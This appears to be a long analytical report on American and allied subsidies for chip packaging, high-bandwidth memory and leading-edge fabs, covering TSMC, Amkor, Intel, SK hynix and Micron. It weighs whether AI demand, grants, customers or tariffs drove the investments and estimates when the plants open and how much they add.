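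Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told Nellis and Cherney in April 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS and 3D stacking in Arizona "before 2029", and TSMC executives said that construction had begun. Zhang was referring to capability, so volume production could come later. On 4 December 2026 TSMC said only that early construction work had started during the year. It did not say which packaging lines would handle which chips, or when, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

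It is also unclear how many packaging plants TSMC will build. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) counts ten logic fabs and two packaging facilities in the enlarged plan, so all four added plants are fabs. But TSMC says on its Arizona page that the extra money will also pay for packaging, on top of the two facilities already planned.

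Amkor should open first, since it plans to finish its Peoria building by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from it in Arizona, and it has added 67 acres to its original 104, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026). The schedule leaves about half a year to install and tune the equipment, whereas TSMC's second Arizona fab needs about two years between the finished building and volume production. Packaging tools are simpler than those in a logic fab, so Amkor's plan is plausible, but it leaves little room for delay.

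Amkor's opening may not end the round trip for AI chips. TrendForce reported in 2025 that TSMC would keep the chip-on-wafer stage and Amkor would do the on-substrate stage. If that division still holds, and Amkor opens in early 2028 but TSMC's plant opens at the end of that year, dies from Phoenix would have to fly to Taiwan for the first stage before returning to Peoria for the second. Amkor could avoid this by doing both stages itself. Zhang said in April that the two companies were still discussing what Amkor could offer, and the June agreement may have settled that question. Apple is also a customer, so phone and laptop chips will probably take some of Amkor's capacity.

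Intel already packages advanced chips in the United States, at a factory it opened in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024. Its method, EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), places small silicon bridges inside the substrate, under the edges where two dies meet. These bridges replace the large interposer, so production isn't limited by how few interposers fit on a wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help power the latest memory.

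TrendForce reported in April 2026 that the shortage of TSMC's CoWoS packaging was leading buyers to look at Intel's EMIB, and that Intel was using its American factories as a selling point. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, C. C. Wei welcomed EMIB-T when an analyst asked about it. TSMC can benefit from Intel's packaging because it earns most of its revenue from wafers and can sell more of them if someone else packages the dies. TSMC claims to be the only company producing packages five times the size of the largest die, which suggests that in late 2026 Intel was not yet making the biggest AI packages in volume. Designers who switch also have to redesign the package, so Intel is more useful for chips now in development than for those already on sale.

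Intel, too, may depend partly on Amkor. Burke (2026), in *Amkor Q4 2025 Earnings*, argues that even where Intel attaches the dies itself, it needs Amkor for final assembly and testing at scale. Burke, an analyst, inferred this from Amkor's results, and neither company has confirmed it.

### Did AI demand or public money drive the shift?

AI demand would have led to a large expansion of packaging without any American subsidy. Wei said in July 2026 that tight packaging capacity was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers. Earlier that year, according to t.media, he said demand for CoWoS was growing roughly 80 percent a year, enough to more than triple it in two years.

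Private spending is also much larger than the grants. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 10 to 20 percent of that, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Amkor's grant, the packaging research awards and the seven letters of intent add up to about $2.7 billion over several years, if the department pays all of it. TSMC does not give a figure for packaging alone, which would be smaller, but the gap is probably still wide.

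TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan are well ahead of those it plans for Arizona. The company is building one of the world's largest packaging bases on sugarcane fields in Chiayi county. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) attributes the speed of the work to TSMC's strong finances. When builders found archaeological remains on one plot, TSMC moved ahead with the plant next to it, which was already receiving equipment in December 2025. The first Chiayi plant was in mass production by July 2026, more than two years before TSMC's target for Arizona. TSMC also reportedly plans to introduce a new packaging method, CoPoS, at Chiayi, with mass production in late 2028 or 2029 (EMSNow, *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground on U.S. Advanced Packaging Plants in 2028*). If TSMC keeps to this pattern, Arizona will get each new packaging method after Taiwan does.

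Public money probably mattered more for Amkor than for TSMC, because packaging contractors have thin margins. Amkor's gross margin was 16.7 percent at the end of 2025, while TSMC's was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If working in the United States raised production costs by 10 percent and neither company could raise prices, Amkor's costs per $100 of sales would rise from $83.30 to $91.63, halving its margin to about 8 percent. TSMC's costs would rise from $32.30 to $35.53, leaving a margin of more than 64 percent.

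Burke reports that Amkor's management expected up to $2.85 billion in support for its Arizona campus, in a sentence that also mentions customer commitments. Subtracting the $407 million government grant leaves $2.44 billion. That is about what the 35 percent tax credit for chip factories would provide on $7 billion, the investment Amkor announced for the campus in October 2025. The whole $2.85 billion therefore appears to be government incentives. If so, taxpayers would cover about 41 percent of the campus's cost, with six-sevenths of that support coming through the tax credit.

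The tax credit is equally available for logic and memory fabs, so it cannot explain why Amkor and others chose packaging, but it does make Arizona more attractive than Asia. Amkor is also expanding AI packaging in South Korea and Vietnam, where it gets no American credit, so demand alone was enough to justify new capacity there. Most likely, AI demand determined how much packaging capacity companies built, and American incentives brought some of it to Arizona.

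Customers probably influenced the location too. Amkor first announced the Peoria plant in November 2023, with Apple as its first customer, eight months before it reached preliminary terms on a grant. But it had already applied for the money, so this timing doesn't show that it would have built the plant without the grant. TSMC's ten-year agreement makes Amkor's future sales more certain, but the companies describe it as a framework, which may not oblige TSMC to buy a fixed amount.

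American officials and TSMC explain the larger Arizona plan differently, and each account serves the side giving it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. Wei told investors that the investment responded to demand from American customers, thanked US governments for their support, and said the schedule would depend on the market. Direct subsidies, at least, were a small part of TSMC's finances by then. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC received NT$505 million (about $16 million) from the American, Japanese and German governments combined, almost 99 percent less than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto unit fab swings to profit in Q1* (2026). A single quarter can be unusually low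 because governments pay grants as companies reach milestones.

### What stays abroad

Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, says the partnership with TSMC will offer customers a fully American supply chain from wafers through packaging and testing. Even if it does, some components in the package will come from abroad.

Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a packaging plant in Arizona would have to import it. Substrates are made mainly in Asia, by companies such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. T-glass, the glass cloth used in the most advanced substrates, comes largely from one Japanese company, Nittobo. Both substrates and T-glass were scarce in 2026. The American research awards for substrates could eventually produce alternatives. Absolics, for example, is developing glass-core substrates in Georgia, but designers would have to test them for years before trusting them with an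 expensive chip.

Some of this work depends on cooperation with Japan. Cytera points to US-JOINT, a group of 12 American and Japanese equipment and materials companies that shares clean rooms and test lines for new packaging methods. This can shorten development, but the members will still make many of the materials in Japan.

After packaging, chips still have to be assembled into servers. Taiwanese companies do much of this work in Asia and Mexico, though Foxconn and Wistron have been setting up AI server plants in Texas. A chip with logic from Phoenix and packaging from Peoria could therefore still leave the United States before it reaches an American data centre.

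The formula for total output also applies to chips made entirely in the United States. Suppose that in 2029 American fabs supply logic for 1 million AI chips, and American packaging plants can handle 600,000. If American factories make enough HBM for 100,000 chips and enough substrates for 50,000, only 50,000 chips could be made entirely in the United States. The packaging plants would need imported parts to finish the other 550,000.

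## Can subsidies move high-bandwidth memory production out of South Korea?

The US government is paying part of the cost of a plant that SK hynix is building in West Lafayette, Indiana. The plant could supply American packaging lines with HBM they would otherwise have to import, but it will only stack and test memory, and the DRAM wafers will still come from South Korea. Micron's subsidised fabs in the United States and Japan will make wafers, but Micron has no memory fabs in South Korea, so these projects add supply elsewhere without moving any Korean production.

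### How a memory stack is made

Manufacturers make HBM in three stages, often in different factories. First, a fab makes wafers of DRAM dies. Unlike ordinary DRAM dies, these have thousands of vertical copper connections, called through-silicon vias, which carry data and power between the layers of the finished stack.

Each stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. Memory makers used to produce base dies on their own DRAM lines, but for HBM4, SK hynix buys them from TSMC and Samsung makes them in its own logic fabs. CNAS counts parts of memory chips among the products that use scarce logic wafers, so a shortage at TSMC can now delay SK hynix's memory as well as Nvidia's processors.

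Finally, a packaging plant grinds the DRAM wafers until they are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cuts out the dies and stacks 12 or more of them on a base die, bonding them together. It fills the gaps between them with resin and tests the stack. This work needs clean rooms and precise bonding machines but no EUV scanners, and a packaging plant costs much less than a DRAM fab.

Wafer production is harder to relocate, partly because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The vertical connections, and the circuits that drive HBM's very wide data link, take up silicon that could otherwise hold memory cells. Fewer dies survive the extra processing. One bad layer can also ruin a whole stack, including the good dies in it. These effects multiply:

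wafer area relative to ordinary DRAM = relative die area ÷ (relative die yield × stack yield)

Suppose HBM dies need twice the area per gigabyte of standard DRAM dies, and their yield is 80 percent as high. If each of 12 bonding steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, 78 percent of stacks survive, and HBM would need 2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.78) = 3.2 times the wafer area per gigabyte. With 16 bonding steps, it would need about 3.5 times the area. Micron told investors in June 2026 that the ratio of HBM's wafer area to standard DRAM's increases with every generation of HBM.

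### What SK hynix will do in Indiana

SK hynix announced the Indiana project in April 2024, planning to invest $3.87 billion and begin volume production in the second half of 2028. In December 2024 the US government finalised up to $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans. NIST's page on the award, *SK hynix (Indiana)*, still gives the 2028 date.

Construction began in April 2026. SK hynix (2026) now puts the investment at over $4 billion. It plans to open the clean room by October 2028 and start volume production in the second half of 2029, a year later than first planned. The first product will be HBM4E, the successor to the memory in Rubin, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News.

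The grant covers about 11 percent of the investment. If all the spending qualifies, the 35 percent tax credit could add up to $1.4 billion, raising the subsidized share to as much as 46 percent. Some of the spending may not qualify, because the site includes a research facility.

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the plant could process several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year, according to The Investor's *SK weighs further US expansion beyond Indiana*. A Rubin chip contains 96 DRAM dies. If the plant processes 400,000 wafers a year and 350 dies from each end up in working stacks, it could supply memory for about 1.5 million Rubin chips a year. Chips on sale in 2029 will probably carry more memory, so the plant would supply fewer of them.

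The plant will add to the world's HBM supply only if a lack of stacking capacity limits production. If DRAM wafers are scarcer than stacking capacity, the Indiana plant will use wafers that a Korean plant could have stacked. Wafers seem quite likely to be scarcer, because Kwak expects memory to stay in short supply through the end of 2030, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on Indiana Packaging Plant, Eyes HBM4E by 3Q29* (2026). SK hynix is also adding stacking capacity in South Korea, where it broke ground on a new packaging plant in Cheongju in April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix breaks ground for new packaging fab in Cheongju* (2026).

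### Which disruptions the Indiana plant guards against

If a fire, a strike or contamination stopped one of SK hynix's stacking plants in South Korea, the Indiana plant could keep processing its own wafers and, if it had spare machines, take on some of the stopped plant's work. During a shortage it will probably have few spare machines, so it would replace little of the lost output.

The Indiana plant would offer little protection if war on the Korean peninsula, a blockade, a long power failure at the DRAM fabs or a Korean export ban cut off its wafers. It could run only until it had used up its stock. At 400,000 wafers a year, eight weeks of production would take about 62,000 wafers. A government could pay SK hynix to keep a larger stock, which would be more useful with a stacking plant nearby. Micron could not simply send replacement wafers from Idaho, because each memory maker designs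 its DRAM dies, base die and bonding process to work together.

SK hynix's stacking plant in Indiana would also need base dies. If the company still buys them from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan in 2029, a shutdown of those fabs would stop the plant even if South Korea were unaffected.

If TSMC's packaging lines in Arizona are late, Korean wafers would be shipped to Indiana to be stacked into HBM, then back across the Pacific to Taiwan to be joined to processors.

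### Where Micron's plants fit in

Micron's three American projects can receive up to $6.4 billion in federal grants, including up to $275 million for Virginia. The new fabs can also claim the tax credit. Micron receives the grants in instalments. For example, its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) mention a payment tied to a construction milestone in Idaho.

| Site | Stage | Public money | Current date | Serves HBM? |
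|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boise, Idaho | DRAM wafers | Part of the $6.4 billion, plus tax credit | First wafers in mid-2027 | Probably, with stacking elsewhere |
| Clay, New York | DRAM wafers | Part of the $6.4 billion, plus tax credit | First wafers around 2030 | Possibly, after 2030 |
| Manassas, Virginia | Older types of DRAM | Up to $275 million | Upgrade of a working fab | No, mainly cars, industry and defence |
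| Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM wafers | Up to ¥500 billion, according to press reports | Equipment arrives from late 2028 | Yes |
| Singapore | Stacking and testing | No sum announced | First output in early 2027 | Yes |

Micron's $7 billion plant in Singapore is the closest to production. Micron broke ground in January 2025 and planned to begin operations in 2026. It moved in the first machine on 19 November 2026 and now expects the first output in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026). Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) compares six planned packaging and substrate plants, and only this one has a start date before 2028. Nobody has announced a grant for this plant, even though it is due to open first.

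Singapore will also depend on imported DRAM wafers. At the groundbreaking, trade minister Gan Kim Yong described Singapore as Micron's main site for advanced NAND, a type of storage memory that HBM does not use. The DRAM will probably come from Micron's fabs in Japan and Taiwan, and perhaps later from Idaho.

The Hiroshima expansion is the clearest case of a subsidy for HBM wafers. Micron is spending 1.5 trillion yen (about $9.3 billion) there on advanced memory, particularly HBM (Hsiao, *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*, 2026). The Japanese government is supporting the project (Darth Sahara, *Micron расширит производство HBM-памяти в Японии за $9,2 млрд*, 2026), and if press reports of up to 500 billion yen are right, taxpayers will cover as much as a third of the cost. Equipment will start arriving in the second half of 2028 (Evertiq, *Micron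 breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility*, 2026), so the new clean room is unlikely to produce much before 2029.

Micron plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035, and its long-term goal is to make 40 percent of its DRAM there (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). That goal covers all DRAM, much of which will go into servers, phones and PCs. Micron said in 2025 that it would also bring HBM packaging to the United States, but it gave no opening date. Without that packaging plant, wafers made in Idaho would have to go to Asia for stacking, while the Indiana plant would stack wafers imported from South Korea. No HBM stack could then be made entirely in the United States, even though both stages took place there.

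Production outside South Korea has its own risks. In November 2026, Micron effectively stopped building a new plant in Taoyuan, Taiwan, during a dispute over bonuses and profit sharing, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수* (권, 2026). The plant would cost up to $4.5 billion, and Micron had planned to open it in 2028. Micron's existing plants in Taiwan kept running normally.

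### How much HBM could come from outside South Korea by 2030?

Micron makes all its HBM outside South Korea, so its market share is a reasonable guide to non-Korean production today. Counterpoint Research estimated that Micron earned 21 percent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 18 percent in the second, when Samsung gained ground. Micron's share of wafers could be a few percentage points higher or lower than its share of revenue.

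If SK hynix and Samsung still make all their HBM wafers in South Korea in 2030, and their only stacking plant abroad is in Indiana, then the share of wafers made outside South Korea would equal Micron's share. The share of stacking done outside South Korea would equal Micron's share plus the Indiana plant's. This simple estimate leaves out China's own HBM effort, which serves a market that US limits on HBM sales have partly cut off.

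| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's share of world HBM | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Wafers Indiana processes in 2030 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| HBM wafers worldwide in 2030 | 12 million | 10 million | 7 million |
| Indiana's share of stacking | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| **HBM wafers from outside South Korea** | **15%** | **20%** | **30%** |
| **HBM stacking outside South Korea** | **17%** | **24%** | **37%** |

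In the middle case, about a fifth of wafer production and a quarter of stacking take place outside South Korea, compared with roughly a fifth of each in 2026. In the low case, Indiana's production builds up slowly and Samsung keeps taking customers from Micron. The high case requires the Hiroshima and Idaho plants to open on time and Micron to win far more HBM orders than it has so far.

The worldwide number of wafers is the weakest assumption, because memory makers do not publish it, but it has little effect on the result. If the middle case used 20 million wafers, Indiana's share would fall from 4 to 2 percent. Micron's share has a much larger effect. Samsung could also raise the non-Korean share by 3 percentage points if it has 30 percent of the market and moves a tenth of its stacking abroad.

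The American share of wafers would be even smaller. If Micron made a quarter of its HBM wafers in Idaho in 2030, the United States would supply 5 percent of the world's HBM wafers in the middle case. But Micron might use Idaho only for ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce and very profitable.

### Did subsidies, customers or tariffs move the plants?

SK hynix's Indiana plant is the best evidence that subsidies matter. The company chose the site in April 2024, soon after a year in which memory makers lost money, and Asia Business Daily reported at the time that the company expected federal support. SK hynix also gave Purdue University's research, skilled graduates, and state and local support as reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix confirms it will bring next-gen HBM manufacturing to the US*. The timing of construction is also consistent with subsidies playing a role, since SK hynix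 started in April 2026 and Congress had originally limited the tax credit to projects that broke ground by the end of that year.

Samsung responded differently to a similar offer. Its preliminary agreement with the Commerce Department in April 2024 included an HBM packaging plant in Texas, but the final agreement that December provided a smaller grant and left out the plant. Samsung was struggling to sell its HBM to Nvidia at the time, so it had less reason to build extra stacking capacity. A grant seems to have worked for SK Hynix, which already had more HBM customers than it could serve.

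Those customers are the main alternative to subsidies as an explanation. Reuters reports that SK hynix wants to produce closer to Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Micron told investors in June 2026 that customers value its plans for American supply and that its long-term contracts reflect this. By September it had signed 26 such contracts, with about $150 billion in sales still to come, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*, a Chinese report on Micron's results. Customers had backed them with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. This sum is five times Micron's American grants. However, the contracts cover memory from all its plants, and Micron has not said how much extra anyone pays for American supply.

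By 2026 Micron hardly needed public money to afford its fabs. Its operations generated $44 billion of cash in one quarter, almost seven times the most it could receive in grants. It plans to buy back more shares from 9 December 2026, exactly two years after it signed its final grant agreement, which suggests that the agreement limited buybacks until then. The grants probably mattered more in 2022 and 2023, when Micron was planning the fabs, because memory prices were collapsing and it could easily have postponed construction.

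SK hynix chose Indiana before the current US administration took office, so tariff threats cannot explain its initial choice, though they may explain why it went ahead despite the delay. In January 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said memory makers could build in America or pay a 100 percent tariff, and in July he called again for more domestic production. TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper Energy Economy, reports that the threat added urgency to Korean chipmakers' American plans.

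A tariff's effect on HBM depends on how the government designs it. Most stacks go to Taiwan first and enter the United States inside finished chips or servers, so a duty on imported memory alone would not apply to them. Washington was also considering a tariff on finished products, which would cover them. But HBM from Indiana might also go to Taiwan for packaging, in which case SK hynix would gain little unless the rules gave credit for work done in the United States on an imported server's components.

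The most likely explanation for SK hynix's stacking plant in Indiana is that subsidies made it affordable in 2024, and that strong demand and tariff threats made it hard to abandon in 2026. None of these has moved the company's DRAM wafer production out of South Korea. In August 2026, the month of the Indiana ceremony, its board approved 35.2 trillion won (about $25 billion) for the second phase of fab construction in South Korea, roughly six times the cost of the Indiana plant. The South Korean government also treats advanced DRAM processes as a national core technology and can review their transfer abroad, so even a much larger American grant might not bring a Korean DRAM fab to the United States.

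## Will subsidised factories open in time to matter for AI?

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 and gave no date for the first chips. If the fab takes as long as the company's first two in Phoenix, volume production will begin between mid-2030 and late 2031. At recent growth rates, the world's output of AI compute would be more than 50 times larger by then. Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts before the fab opens.

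### From announcement to volume production

After announcing a fab, a chipmaker needs land, power, water and permits. Builders then put up the shell and the clean room. In an industry conference talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, said a large fab can have 40,000 square metres of clean room and 2,000 machines. Each machine needs about 50 connections to power, gases, water and other supplies.

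Once the machines are running, engineers process test wafers and adjust the settings until the results match those of the fab they are copying. Each customer also has to check that its designs work on the new line. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to pass through a fab, so engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of a change.

Yield, the share of dies that work, usually starts low and rises with practice. If a wafer has room for 60 large AI dies, a yield of 40 percent gives 24 working dies and a yield of 80 percent gives 48. A new fab can therefore double its output without adding machines, but in its first year it supplies much less than a mature fab of the same size.

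According to SemiWiki, TSMC's C. C. Wei told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years in total. In July he gave a figure of five to seven years for A14, the process that will follow TSMC's 2 nanometre generation, but that includes developing the process. The Arizona fabs avoid most of that development work because they copy processes that already run in Taiwan.

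### Why fabs take longer in the United States

Three comparisons find that American fabs take longer to build than Taiwanese ones, although each measures something different. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) uses records of about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* models a fab for 28 nanometre chips, a much older generation than AI chips use. Exyte bases its estimate on its own experience as a builder and starts counting earlier than the others, from permits and design.

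| What the figure measures | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Construction start to production, average for 2010–2020 | 21 months | 30 months |
| Construction start to first output, 28 nanometre fab | 12–16 months | 24 months |
| Permits and design to first wafers, Exyte's estimate | about 20 months | 38 months |

The gap ranges from 8 to 18 months. None of the figures is specific to leading-edge logic, and VerWey's American average for 2010–2020 is based on only 22 projects.

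Exyte attributes much of the American delay to permits and to builders not working around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. McKinsey Global Institute thinks permits matter less, because they add only a few months and companies can obtain many of them during construction. VerWey emphasises permits, but VerWey's data fit McKinsey's view better. VerWey measured from the start of construction, after much of the permitting, and American fabs still took nine months longer.

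Experience probably explains much of the rest. Blaschitz says construction drawings in Taiwan contain half the detail of Western ones because the builders do the same work every day. A government can speed up permits by changing its rules, but builders gain this experience only by building more fabs. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* reports that TSMC began work on its third Arizona fab within hours of receiving the permit in spring 2025. But TSMC does not plan to move in the first tools until September 2027.

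A fab's building costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while the tools cost about the same everywhere. If a fab in Taiwan needs $16 billion of tools and a $4 billion building, doubling the cost of the building raises the total from $20 billion to $24 billion, or by 20 percent. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* reports the same overall cost difference between the West and Asia.

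Estimates of the cost per wafer vary more. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, calculated that a wafer made in America would cost less than 10 percent more than one made in Taiwan if identical fabs opened in both places at the same time. A cost model from Hutcheson's own firm, TechInsights, puts the American wafer at more than twice the cost. TSMC has written off many of the tools in its older Taiwanese fabs, which probably accounts for part of the difference. A new fab in Taiwan would also lack that advantage.

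Subsidies can close a cost gap of this size. McKinsey Global Institute calculates that support worth half of a German fab's investment would cut its cost per wafer from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the Taiwanese level. Similar sums would not remove the delay, because construction crews would still lack the experience that comes from ten years of practice.

Meanwhile, TSMC keeps adding capacity quickly in Taiwan. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new 3 nanometre fab in Tainan would reach volume production in the first half of 2027, before the one in Arizona. In October, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), the company was planning another there for the first half of 2028, less than two years away. It is also converting 5 nanometre tools to make 3 nanometre chips, which needs no new building.

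### Promised and actual opening dates

The table compares the first production date each company gave with its latest one. The dates for Samsung's fab in Texas, Intel's in Ohio and Rapidus's in Japan come from the companies' announcements. TSMC's American grant supports its first three Arizona fabs, and the later ones can still claim the tax credit.

| Project | First promise | Latest date | Progress |
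|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona 1 (4 nm) | 2024 | Met | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona 2 (3 nm) | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Building complete in 2025, tools due from late 2026 |
| TSMC Arizona 3 (2 nm, A16) | End of the decade | End of the decade | Under construction, tools due from September 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona 4 | None | Around 2030, in press reports | Early construction since April 2026 |
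| TSMC Arizona 5 | None | Around 2030, in press reports | Groundbreaking in December 2026 |
| TSMC Arizona 6 | None | Around 2030, in press reports | Planned |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas (2 nm) | Second half of 2024 | 2026 | Speeding up its ramp in April 2026 |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | 2030 or 2031, as of February 2025 | Under construction |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido (2 nm) | 2027 | 2027, as of 2025 | Pilot line running since April 2025 |

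The press dates for TSMC's fourth to sixth fabs look optimistic. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), citing TrendForce, reports that all three are targeted for production by 2030, but Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that construction of the six planned fabs will continue beyond 2030. The third fab could be early. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that tools will arrive at the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year before volume production. With the same interval, the third fab could start production in the second half of 2028, although 2 nanometre production will be new to the Arizona workforce.

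Customers seem to have affected opening dates at least as much as construction did. TSMC (2022) promised 3 nanometre chips from its second Arizona fab in 2026 and later postponed them to 2028. In January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

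Samsung, by contrast, announced its Taylor fab in 2021 but delayed it while it looked for customers. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla there, and by April 2026 it was speeding up 2 nanometre production, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Breaks Ground on First U.S. Advanced Packaging Plant* (2026). Intel slowed its Ohio project to match demand and save cash. Both companies had been awarded billions of dollars in federal support, but this did not make up for the lack of orders.

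Intel's other large American project, in Arizona, went better. By October 2025 the company had put its 18A process, roughly comparable to 2 nanometres, into mass production there, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Intel could fill that fab with its own processors instead of waiting for an outside customer.

Shortages of workers and equipment, as well as demand, can delay factories. TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab in 2023 because it lacked skilled workers to install equipment, though it later recovered most of the lost time. Equipment shortages could cause the next delay. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors in July 2026 that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by December Wei was publicly complaining about a shortage of equipment.

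Rapidus will test how much public money can do for a new company. Japan set it up in 2022 with the backing of eight large firms, and by 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen. The company made working 2 nanometre transistors in July 2025, using technology from IBM. But it had never produced chips in volume, and a good prototype does not show that a fab can achieve a high yield on thousands of wafers a month.

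### How much of the $265 billion plan exists?

TSMC planned to invest $12 billion in Arizona in 2020 and had raised that to $40 billion by the end of 2022. The plan grew to $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. At the groundbreaking in December 2026, President Donald Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC said that its C.C. Wei had been referring to the $100 billion announced in July, which was already part of the $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

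The U.S. Department of Commerce counts 12 logic fabs and packaging plants in the plan. In December 2026 only one was producing chips. The second fab's building was finished, but the fab was not in volume production. TSMC had started work on the third, fourth and fifth fabs and the first packaging plant. The other six factories were only planned.

The mix of logic fabs and packaging plants in the July additions is not settled either. An American official told Bloomberg that the latest $100 billion might pay for three logic fabs and one packaging plant, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026). Wei said "probably" four or more plants of both kinds. TSMC's Arizona page describes the first six fabs as under way and the July additions as something it intends to build.

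The City of Phoenix says about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete, but does not say when that will be. TSMC began making 2 nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and may not make any in Arizona before 2028.

Arizona has usually received each process years after Taiwan. TSMC started 3 nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before the target date for the second Arizona fab. Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC prioritises its newest process when allocating land in Taiwan, because production there can work closely with research and development. TSMC's A14 process is due to enter volume production in 2028. The American chip designer AMD plans to use it in Arizona, but neither AMD nor TSMC has given a year, according to GeekRadar.

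The delay matters less than it once would have. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, but is now building 3 nanometre fabs in three countries because AI companies want so many of those chips. It should therefore find buyers for the 3 nanometre chips it makes in Arizona in 2027. Some of its Arizona capacity will go to uses other than AI, however. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the first Arizona fab in 2026, for products such as phones, tablets and watches.

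### How much does a fab add after four years of growth?

While builders work on a fab, the rest of the industry keeps growing. Suppose output grows by a factor g each year, the fab takes L years, and its planned production equals a share s of today's output. On the day it opens at full production, the industry is gᴸ times as large, so:

share on opening = s ÷ gᴸ

CNAS reports that AI compute is tripling every year. If that continues, it will grow 81-fold (3⁴) in four years, the middle of Wei's range for building and ramping up a fab. A fab equal to 10 percent of today's output would then supply about 0.12 percent of the total.

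One large fab could realistically provide a 10 percent share. TSMC's 3 nanometre lines produced up to 175,000 wafers a month in June 2026, a tenth of which is 17,500. In 2022 the company planned for its first two Arizona fabs to make a combined 50,000 a month.

The 0.12 percent figure is far too low because it is based on the new fab making 2026 chips while every other fab makes 2030 chips. Designers keep getting more computing power out of each wafer a fab makes, so it is better to compare the new fab's wafer output with that of all other fabs.

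Growth in leading-edge wafers is harder to estimate. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post on the company's 2026 technology symposium, gives a growth rate of 70 percent a year through 2028 for the 2 nanometre and A16 processes combined. Those processes started from almost nothing, so the figure is much too high for leading-edge wafers as a whole. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 percent in 2026, but part of that comes from higher prices and more expensive products. It seems reasonable to assume growth of 20 percent a year for all leading-edge wafers, though this could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

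| What is growing | Growth factor per year | Share of a 10 percent fab after four years |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute | 3.0 | 0.12% |
| TSMC's 2 nm and A16 capacity | 1.7 | 1.2% |
| TSMC's revenue in 2026 | 1.4 | 2.6% |
| Leading-edge wafers (assumed) | 1.2 | 4.8% |

The last result is about 40 times the first. To see why, suppose that the threefold growth in AI compute comes from total wafer output growing by a factor of 1.2, computing power per wafer by 1.5, and the fraction of wafers that goes to AI by 1.67 (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.67 ≈ 3).

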